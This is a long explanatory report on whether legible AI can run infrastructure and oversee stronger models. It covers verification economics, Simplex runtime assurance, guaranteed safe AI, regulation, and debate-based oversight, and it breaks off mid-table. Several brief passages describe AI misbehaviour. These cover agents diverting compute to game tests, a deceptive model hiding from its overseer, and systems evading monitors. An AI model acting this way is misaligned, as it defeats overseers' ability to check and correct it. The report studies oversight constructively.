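*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes this shortfall in a theoretical model of firms that deploy AI agents. Each firm chooses its verification effort B to minimise C(B) + ℓX(B), where C(B) is the cost of that effort and X(B) is the agents' misdirected work that nobody has verified. The factor ℓ measures how much unverified risk affects the firm's own profits, and has the same effect as the buyer's share b. As ℓ approaches zero, firms cut verification to the minimum and deploy unchecked agents for the immediate savings. Having more agents strengthens the incentive to verify, because more of them can go wrong, but only if the firm pays for the consequences.

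A buyer that bears all of its own losses may still spend too little on safety. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some of a firm's computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without doing the work it was meant to measure. As total diversion rises, so does the probability of a disaster that hits every firm. Each investor accounts for its own exposure to the disaster but treats the probability as fixed, because its own agents barely change it. In the model, more spending on verification alone doesn't necessarily leave people better off. When every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable for the agents, and some of the diversion returns. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can help, because it reduces diversion without reducing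 useful output. This result depends on the model's assumptions, and Pinter does not estimate the effect from data, but it gives a reason why individual buyers could spend too little even with full liability. Liability rules, compulsory insurance and direct mandates could all change buyers' incentives.

Even when the legibility tax is low, sellers may not offer a legible system. The short rule list that matched COMPAS, the reoffending score, costs almost nothing to run. But Rudin points out that it offers no obvious way to make money, since a company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could work out the answer themselves. She sees policy as the only way around this obstacle.

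### What people gain by checking

The buyer in the example saved money because its staff caught errors, and most of that saving depended on assuming they halved the risk. If people can follow a system but can't tell when it is wrong, the buyer pays the extra cost without any benefit.

The most relevant case from an electricity grid comes from Rudin, who worked on a project to predict failures across New York City's grid from untidy records, including free-text repair tickets, accounts of cables going back to the 1890s and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Legibility brought the large gains in accuracy, because seeing what a model relied on exposed false assumptions about how the data had arisen and let the team correct the records. The most accurate predictors they found were simple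 models built through this process. However, the project only predicted failures, and operators would have much less time to learn from a system that has to respond to a failure in progress.

Legibility can also expose errors in a system's inputs. Rudin notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all surveys contain at least one error. A judge who can't see the calculation can't easily tell whether an error affected the score. The score also ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges who don't know this may not realise they have to allow for it separately.

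The gain is less certain for larger models. Regulators would like to know that a system contains no dangerous mechanism, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes credibly establishing such claims as a largely unsolved problem, even for models with public weights. An operator can sometimes gain a lot from finding one bad assumption, but ruling out every bad assumption takes much stronger evidence, and buyers who want that assurance can't yet get it, however much extra they pay.

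Catalini and colleagues suggest finding the roles where checking matters most by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. AI products first spread widely in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are dangerous because firms have a reason to skip the verification. A legible system is most useful in such a role if it makes verification cheaper.

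### Microscope AI

Legibility could be so valuable in some roles that people would use an AI only to learn from it, and make the decisions themselves. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, called this microscope AI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of his position, explains the idea with Google Translate. People normally use it to get translations, but with microscope AI they would access the knowledge of languages stored inside it.

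Hubinger describes a process in which developers train a model to predict some body of data, then use transparency tools to verify that it only predicts and doesn't search for ways to reach a goal. People then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned and apply that knowledge to their own decisions. The model never acts, so nobody has to trust it with control. The verification may be difficult even in principle, because a good enough model of the world can answer questions such as "what is the best action for this person?", and answering them may require a search.

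Whether microscope AI could compete depends on how many decisions people have to make. Hubinger argues that it won't help with fine motor control, or with low-level decisions so numerous that hiring people to make them would cost too much. If each decision took a person five minutes, a thousand decisions a year would take about 83 hours, while 10 million would require roughly 500 full-time staff. But if people want advanced AI mainly for a small number of important decisions, such as those involved in running a company or directing AI research, a person in the loop costs little by comparison, and better understanding might be enough to make those decisions competitive. Customers might also pay extra for a human decision-maker, who may be easier to negotiate with.

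Olah was less hopeful and generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, AI systems that act by themselves. But he thought a coalition with very good interpretability tools and a strong lead over its rivals might be able to use only microscopes for some time. Whether microscopes can compete depends mainly on how much of the valuable work consists of big decisions that can wait for a person.

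Chess provides a small test of whether people can learn from a stronger system in this way. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched the internal states of AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, for concepts it used. The study kept those that another AI could learn from examples and that described AlphaZero's games better than human games. It then chose positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four grandmasters as puzzles. The players first tried one set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

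All four players chose AlphaZero's move on a larger share of puzzles after the lessons, rising from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, because each position takes a strong player a long time to analyse, and the sets may have differed in difficulty. Every player also had the same training, so part of the gain could have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. After lessons on a few concepts, these players, who are among the world's best, still missed AlphaZero's move about half the time.

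A second case shows how the knowledge might still reach many decisions. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire examined a model with 7 billion parameters that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Nine internal features accounted for most of the diagnosis, and all of them tracked fragment length, which researchers had not previously linked systematically to the disease. Goodfire then built a simple formula from 11 measurements of fragment length. On a separate group of 25 people, the formula scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means it ranks every patient above every healthy person. The uncertainty range was 0.56 to 0.95, so the formula could be excellent or barely better than chance. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how researchers collected the samples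 rather than the disease.

If the result holds up, a clinic could run the formula on any number of patients for almost nothing, and a doctor could follow every step. People would do the expensive work only once, to make the discovery, rather than for each diagnosis. Hubinger allows for this, suggesting that microscope AI might teach people how to build other, safe systems for tasks too numerous for people to do themselves. This works only if people can put what the opaque model has learned into a simple form, as they could with fragment length but might not be able to with protein folding.

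People may cost more than compute in either case. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that most scientists can't use microscope AI because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the scientific field being studied, and few people have all three. A buyer would have to budget for these experts' salaries.

### Fixed standards and contests

All these calculations assume that a legible system can do the job. The multiple k compares two systems that do the same work, so it is undefined where no legible system can do that work. Sparse models, for example, have so far stayed interpretable only at small sizes, and a buyer who needs a much more capable one can't get it by paying more. A legible system that makes more ordinary mistakes than a competing system could also raise the chance of failure, even if its operators catch many of them.

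In a fixed-standard role, a system does well enough once it meets a set standard, however strong other systems become. In a contest role, success depends on its strength relative to another system, such as an attacker or the system it supervises. For example, solving a given set of chess puzzles is a fixed standard that a player can learn to meet, and the puzzles don't get harder when somebody trains a better program. A game against AlphaZero is a contest, and the grandmasters would still lose it after their lessons.

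In a fixed-standard role, the legibility tax is bounded, because the buyer pays k times the price of an adequate opaque system and gets an adequate legible one. In a contest role, the tax is a handicap. If k is 10 and both sides spend the same, the legible side performs like an opaque system with a tenth of the budget. It can match its opponent by spending ten times as much, but only until the opponent spends more. How this changes as compute gets cheaper and opaque systems improve affects whether they displace legible ones.

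Of the three proposed roles, critical infrastructure is closest to having a fixed standard. A grid has to keep voltage and frequency within limits, and those limits don't change when a laboratory releases a stronger model. An opaque system might run the grid more cheaply, but a legible one that stays within the limits can still supply power reliably. Parts of the role are competitive, however. An attacker with better AI can find weaknesses that a weaker defender misses, and an operator can struggle to follow neighbours that use AI, as in RAND's simulations. Parts of the role also don't meet the criterion of involving few decisions. Engineers can examine a plan to connect a new data centre, but automatic controls act within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to read their reasoning first, so people would have to verify those controls in advance.

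Of the three roles, overseeing other AI systems is the most like a contest, because the supervised system may be stronger than the overseer and may try to hide what it is doing. Hubinger, discussing a scheme in which a person inspects a model with help from an earlier version of it, warns that a deceptive model might be able to hide even from a stronger overseer if hiding is easier than detecting. He expects that balance to depend on the overseer's transparency tools. Oversight is closer to meeting a fixed standard when the output has a decisive test, as a formal proof does. Oversight also involves the most decisions of the three roles, unless the overseer examines only a sample or only the most dangerous actions.

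Alignment research lies between the two. Whether an experiment replicates or a proof is valid doesn't depend on how strong other systems are, and an unnoticed error could cause large losses. But the research has to apply to the newest models and arrive before developers rely on them, so the standard rises as those models improve. The work also mixes a few big decisions with many small ones. Choosing which problem to pursue fits Hubinger's case for a person informed by a microscope, while writing code and running thousands of experiments is the kind of work where he expects microscopes to be of little use.

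## Can legible systems run critical infrastructure, and do rules reserve that role for them?

Engineers can already run dangerous equipment with a controller that nobody can verify. They let it act while the equipment is well inside its safe limits, and a simpler controller takes over before the equipment crosses them. If this works for AI, a power grid may not need a fully legible system. Grid operators would need to understand only the limits, the switching mechanism and the simpler controller, so the legibility tax would apply only to those parts.

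### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way for factories and defence systems to adopt new software without risking an accident. They describe a plant whose researchers had found a change that improved yield and quality. The plant never adopted it, because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify that code had brought the whole process down.

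A common safeguard is to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority output. This protects against a broken computer but not against design errors, which every copy shares. It also makes upgrades awkward, because a new version has no effect until most of the copies run it, and then any bug in it can affect the plant. Sha and colleagues instead let two controllers give different commands, as long as both satisfy the same requirements. For example, an aircraft's cabin pressure system and its oxygen masks work differently, but either can keep the passengers alive.

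The arrangement works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the possible states of the equipment into operational states, mishap states (which involve damage or injury) and the hazardous states in between.
2. They write down the boundary of the operational states as a safety specification, separate from performance goals such as a fast response.
3. A high-performance controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command.
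4. A decision module predicts the state that would follow. If a simple, verified controller could still recover from that state, the command goes ahead.
5. Otherwise, the module rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.
6. Once the equipment is safely back inside its limits, the high-performance controller can resume.

To keep the system safe, the decision module only has to work out whether the simple controller could recover after a command, not whether the command is a good one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains this by comparing sorting a list with controlling an aircraft. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, while a slow one is proven correct. A checker can let the fast program rearrange a list, prevent it from adding or deleting items, and read through the result once to see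 whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the job. A command to an aircraft has no such test, because it may be impossible to tell in the moment whether the command is right, but the module can still work out whether the simple controller could recover afterwards.

Simplex therefore sets no conditions on the internals of the high-performance controller. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The researchers report that control could improve but not degrade. A neural network could replace the audience's code. Sha also counts people among the components that nobody can verify, such as a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery.

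*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) also drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance. It replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs, so both controllers can be opaque. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 fighter aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. People need to trust only the checks and the description of what counts as safe.

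### Two uses in aircraft

The Boeing 777 airliner has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha described the design. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

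*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the rescues made by the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio three times without effect. Auto GCAS then took over from the pilot, who was the unverified controller in this case, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

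The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, but the events were real emergencies, which are better evidence than a laboratory test. The laboratory also estimates that the system could prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground.

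### How engineers find the safe limits

Equipment can be within every limit and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but which no driver could stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no limit from the smaller set from which a controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The switch has to keep the system inside the smaller set.

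For a car driving straight at a wall, this set has a simple formula. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest braking the car can manage, the car can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second and the wall is 50 metres away. The highest safe speed is then about 28 metres per second, or 102 kilometres per hour. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels almost 3 metres between checks, so the backup has to act slightly before the boundary. Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car only half as quickly as the engineers assumed. The monitor would still permit 102 kilometres per hour, and the car would hit the wall at 72. The proof's logic would be correct, but its assumption about the brakes would be false.

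Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance or check individual states during operation. Advance calculation leaves little to compute later, but it is often infeasible for systems with many variables. It also tends to produce a set much smaller than the true one, so the backup would intervene when it didn't need to. To check a state during operation, engineers simulate the backup's recovery manoeuvre from that state and see whether it stays within the limits. This scales better and adapts more easily when conditions change, but the simulation is less reliable for longer recoveries.

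Auto GCAS uses the second method. According to AFRL, it relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database, and scans the ground around the aircraft's current and projected positions. It can therefore protect a pilot only from terrain that the database represents correctly. Researchers are still working on this problem for Simplex. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover.

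Sha and colleagues cite the circuit breaker as a familiar device that acts when equipment leaves its operational limits. It cuts off a current that grows too large. Protecting one line this way is fairly easy, but protecting a whole grid is much harder, because disconnecting a line shifts its power onto other lines. Whether the grid can recover from a given state depends on which lines are out of service, how much power each generator has in reserve and what neighbouring operators are doing.

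A backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. A car can stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle at a safe height, but a grid can't just shut down, because a blackout is one of the harms people want to prevent. Its backup controller would have to keep supplying power, perhaps at higher cost, while staff found the fault. That is still easier than running the grid at the lowest possible cost, and operators have long done it with conventional tools. A legible system is more likely to manage this simpler job than to match an opaque one in ordinary operation.

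Engineers must also write down everything they care about. A controller could meet limits on voltage and frequency by disconnecting a whole city, unless engineers also specify which customers must keep their power. Writing specifications is "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems, according to a source quoted by Hobbs and colleagues.

They also advise against using a monitor and a backup where a simple controller can meet the requirements alone, or where engineers can exhaustively verify the main controller, because the extra components add cost, can fail and give attackers more ways in. Legible systems can therefore run infrastructure equipment themselves where they perform well enough. Elsewhere, they can protect it from an opaque controller's mistakes, provided that engineers can describe the safe limits.

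### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI in general. Its design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and a simple program can check the proof. The guarantee may be a limit on a probability, such as the yearly chance of an overload.

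When such a system controls a physical plant, a gatekeeper sits between the AI and the equipment. The AI proposes an action or a whole control policy, with evidence that it is safe. The gatekeeper checks the evidence against the world model and the specification. If the proof succeeds, the proposal goes to the plant. If it fails, or if monitoring shows that the plant no longer behaves as the model predicts, a backup takes over. The AI can be entirely opaque because the gatekeeper relies on the proof, not on the AI's explanations.

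This approach solves part of the diamond-in-the-vault problem. The specification can refer to the position of the diamond itself, so a false camera image doesn't satisfy it. But someone has to build a world model that contains the diamond, the robbers and every way the diamond could be moved. Ontology mismatch therefore remains a problem for whoever builds and reviews the world model. For the grid, known physics already provides much of that model, but it is harder to model how people, markets and neighbouring control systems will respond.

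Let ε be the chance of a violation that the proof allows, and δ the chance that the world model omits or misdescribes something important. The total chance of a violation is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in 100,000 a year and δ is 1% (both figures are invented), the total is at most 1.001%. A proof ten times stronger would lower that limit only to 1.0001%, because nearly all of it comes from δ. Nobody can calculate δ by the same methods, since it concerns what the model leaves out or gets wrong.

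The designs differ in how much people must be able to follow:

| Design | What normally controls the plant | What people must be able to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Legible system throughout | The legible system | The system's own model, reasoning or outputs |
| Simplex | An unverified controller | The safe limits, the switch and the backup controller |
| Black-Box Simplex | An unverified controller | The safe limits and the checks made during operation |
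| Guaranteed safe AI | An opaque AI | The world model, the specification and the proof checker |

In the last three designs, the opaque system handles most of the task, and only the parts that limit it are legible. This costs less than making the whole system legible, but it helps staff less with mistakes that stay within the limits. An opaque controller could waste fuel or wear out equipment for years without triggering the backup. A gatekeeper also wouldn't expose false assumptions the way legible models did in Rudin's New York grid project.

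### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a design is the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The 2024 paper's first author, David Dalrymple, directed it. The original plan had three parts. The first would build a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would use frontier AI to help experts model complicated systems and to train controllers that people could verify. The third would test the results in real applications.

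University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that the programme has £59 million in funding and that nine teams would work on applications. One project, SAGEflex, concerns Great Britain's electricity grid, which will have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, too many for traditional central control. The Oxford team is studying multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many small controllers learn to make local decisions that work well together. The university says that grid operators have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees. SAGEflex set out to produce rigorous safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform, all of which are needed before anyone can justify using the method on a live grid.

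ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* had invited teams to run the machine-learning part from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. In late 2025, ARIA stopped the selection with the chief executive's agreement, according to an interview with the programme's director published that November (ARIA, 2025). ARIA also widened the tooling part, which had concentrated on controllers for physical equipment, to include the verification of software and hardware.

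ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* cites the rapid advance of frontier AI as its rationale and names cybersecurity as the first important use for the new tools. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* aims to let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work very quickly. As a sign of what such agents can do, it cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. The testers estimated that the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

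Proofs that take less work would remove one obstacle to building gatekeepers for infrastructure, and ARIA now expects general-purpose AI to supply much of the labour. But it is easier to prove how software will behave than how a power grid will, because a program's text fixes most of what it will do. Faster proof-writing does little to show that a model of the grid is accurate. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser to the programme. *World running out of time for AI safety* (Storyboard18, 2026), which draws on his interview with *The Guardian*, reports his view that a full guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time and that the most realistic course is to control and mitigate the harms.

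### What regulators say about AI in safety functions

Safety regulators have mostly taken a cautious version of the Simplex approach, accepting AI as an adviser or optimiser more readily than as the last protection against an accident. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners, including Britain's, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computing that controls physical equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. The agencies advise that AI such as large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. They leave responsibility for safety with people and tell operators to plan for the AI's failure.

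Aviation regulators are writing rules for machine learning in stages. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. The first kind is easier to approve because the system that flies is the one the developers tested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance sorts applications by how much authority they take from people, and calls for explanations suited to their users. A pilot might need to know why a system recommends a different route, but doesn't need to understand each weight in its network.

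In the same year, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They consider both the consequences of an AI failure and how autonomous the AI is. An AI that helps engineers plan maintenance would therefore face lighter scrutiny than one that could affect a reactor's protection system.

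None of these documents reserves a safety function for legible AI. Conventional controllers with long service records already perform most such functions, so in practice the choice is often between AI and ordinary engineering. A legible system has to match equipment that regulators already trust, but it could give them the evidence they find missing in neural networks.

### What the EU AI Act requires

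The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses, which include AI that serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A recital describes these components as ones that protect the infrastructure or the people around it but aren't necessary for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. An AI that recommends switching actions to save money might therefore not qualify, although its provider would have to consider whether a malfunction could endanger people.

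Article 13 requires systems that qualify to be designed transparently enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

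These duties cover design as well as paperwork, but they don't require legible internals. A provider could plausibly comply with an opaque model that reports its confidence, shows which measurements most influenced a recommendation and has a stop button. Article 13 requires information that helps explain outputs only where applicable, and Article 14 refers to available interpretation tools. These provisions don't clearly forbid a model whose reasoning no tool can explain.

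The Act also gives outsiders little power to test the claim in this area. Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, without an independent body. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions, such as a refused loan, doesn't cover critical infrastructure. On a stricter reading, Article 14 would exclude some black boxes, because nobody can effectively oversee a system whose recommendations they can't evaluate. Regulators or courts could adopt this reading, but a utility choosing equipment today can't count on that.

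*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has also delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The original deadline for infrastructure was August 2026. The Act largely exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline. A privately owned utility that installs an opaque system before December 2027 might therefore run it for years without meeting the new requirements.

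### Buying legible systems

Governments could also favour legible systems when they buy AI, without banning anything. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that US federal agencies prefer interpretable AI, especially for high-stakes uses. An agency comparing bids would count the lack of understanding of a system's inner workings as part of the system's cost.

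Suppose an opaque system costs $1 million and a legible one $1.4 million (invented figures). The legible system wins if the agency adds $500,000 to the opaque bid for the risk of undetected faults, but loses if it adds $300,000. This method makes the agency state what it would pay for legibility, but nobody yet knows how to calculate the amount to add.

The memo's plan needs a ranking of how interpretable different systems are, which the memo acknowledges is currently difficult to define. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could begin work on measurements, but says this may be premature. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes the same gap in research. A new machine-learning method usually has to improve on established benchmarks, but interpretability research has no agreed standards or clear signals of success. Until it does, a vendor could win the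 preference with attractive explanations that reveal little about how its system works.

Other proposals in the memo address the lack of sellers. The government could make an advance market commitment, promising before a product exists to buy it if it meets a set standard, or it could act as a buyer of first resort, becoming the first customer. Either could help a company recover the cost of training a legible model before utilities were ready to buy one. But the memo focuses on national security and federal agencies, while private companies own much of the American grid. A federal preference would affect those companies only indirectly, by helping to create products they could also buy.

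### From a better product to a legal requirement

Supporters of the reserved-role proposal expect laws to follow once someone shows that a safer alternative works, because regulators will then have something specific to require. They cite two American examples, mammography and medicine packaging.

The American College of Radiology began a voluntary accreditation programme for mammography in 1987, but many clinics didn't take part. Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in 1992, and from October 1994 the Act required clinics to have a certificate. To get one, a clinic had to be accredited by a body approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The College became one of these bodies, so its voluntary programme became part of a legal requirement.

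Regulation came much faster in the second case. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. The first deaths were on 29 September, and on 5 November the FDA issued rules requiring packaging with a barrier or indicator that would show customers if somebody had opened it. The FDA first called such packaging "tamper-resistant" and later "tamper-evident". It tightened the rules for capsules in 1989. This history supports the claim that an accident can lead quickly to regulation when a remedy is ready.

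Both examples, however, involved properties that people could test without understanding how an X-ray machine or a seal works inside. The College's reviewers could photograph a standard test object and judge whether the image showed the required details, and a customer can see a broken seal. Legible AI has no comparable test, so after an accident, legislators would struggle to write a rule requiring it. The packaging remedy was also cheap and already feasible, whereas a legible system that can run a grid doesn't yet exist.

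Success in tests doesn't guarantee adoption. The Air Force Research Laboratory followed Auto GCAS with Auto ICAS, which also prevents collisions between aircraft, and demonstrated it in flight in 2017. The laboratory cites a Pentagon projection that the system would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion by 2040 on two types of fighter. A few years after the tests, the system was still waiting for a suitable encrypted data link between aircraft. The military would have borne most of the losses itself, but that wasn't enough to get the system adopted. Courts also haven't required the short rule list that matched COMPAS's accuracy.

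A rule written after an accident may also favour a remedy other than requiring legible systems. The 1982 packaging rules specified what a package had to do and let manufacturers choose how to do it. If an opaque AI caused a blackout, a regulator could likewise require operators to keep the grid within stated limits and have a tested backup. Utilities could meet that requirement with a Simplex switch and keep the opaque system. To reserve the whole role for legible systems, the rule would have to address harms that a switch can't prevent, such as poor decisions within the limits or a failure that nobody can explain afterwards.

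## Can a legible system oversee a stronger opaque one?

Of the three proposed roles, overseeing other AI systems is the hardest for a legible system to fill, because each improvement in the overseen system makes its plans harder to follow and its errors harder to find. Overseen systems can already sometimes get past their monitors.

The main argument for trying to oversee a stronger opaque system with a legible one is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Someone looking for the two primes that multiply to give 8,051 might try each prime in turn and succeed at the 23rd, 83. Anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. For some numbers hundreds of digits long, existing computers can't feasibly find the factors, but they can still check them in an instant. Researchers who work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that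 may be more capable than their supervisors, hope to find similarly easy checks for other kinds of work.

### Formal proof as a certificate

Mathematics offers the cleanest way to check a stronger opaque model's work. The model can write its proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a small trusted program called the kernel then checks it. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or results that it has already checked. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might write them as 2m and 2n and show that their sum is 2(m + n). The kernel can check each step without any account of why the approach works. People have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem, but not the model, and the kernel needs no upgrade when a stronger model appears.

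OpenAI has used Lean on a large scale. In August 2026 it released ten results from an internal model, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model formalised the argument for each result in Lean. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. Most of these results had no certificate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 solved problems with Lean code, about a third, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results.

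The next day, according to Techno-Science, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it has revised 14 others. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. Lean's kernel would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign. Three manuscripts are too few to show how much more reliable the formalised results are, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

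Without a certificate, these proofs were easier to produce than to check. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long, and according to Hindustan Times, mathematicians will likely need years to work out exactly what the model has achieved.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the statement written in Lean, so someone still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with the written paper. It finds that the code often sets stronger conditions on how fast certain functions can change. A theorem with stronger conditions covers fewer cases, just as a proof that every car lighter than a tonne can stop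 within 50 metres doesn't establish the same for all cars. Lean's kernel can therefore accept all the code without having checked the argument in the paper.

The mismatch is probably not fatal in this case. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the problem, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

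A certificate can show that a proof is correct without making it understandable. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the Navier-Stokes proof is technically correct, but James Maynard of the University of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from its 166 pages. A certificate is enough for an overseer that only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but it won't help with questions such as why the model chose its approach.

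Most oversight has no equivalent of the kernel. Suppose an AI agent proposes to move a hospital's records to a new supplier. The overseer has to judge whether the supplier is reliable, whether the staff will cope and whether the plan secretly benefits someone else. The overseer can't settle those questions from axioms, because nobody has a formal definition of "good for the hospital", and some of the consequences will appear only after the move.

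### Debate and consultancy

An overseer without a formal checker has to weigh arguments. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. In a debate, strong AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides who is right. The hope is that a strong critic will expose errors that the judge would miss. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one strong system argues for an answer unopposed.

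Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Debate helped in those where only the debaters could read the passage containing the answer, partly because they quoted evidence the judge had never seen. The advantage shrank when the judge could see everything. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which found that weak judges can assess strong systems in some conditions but fail when the gap between them is too large.

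*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the case in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model then labelled the solution right or wrong. In consultancy the strong model argued alone, while in debate a critic of the same strength also examined the solution and could agree or disagree. Earlier studies often made consultancy look worse than it was by forcing the consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen, whereas here it argued for its own.

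They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most of the answers are right. In the table, the first three pairs worked on programming and the last two on logic puzzles. The solve rate is the share of problems each model solved alone.

| Strong model | Judge | Strong model's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain from debate over consultancy |
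|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
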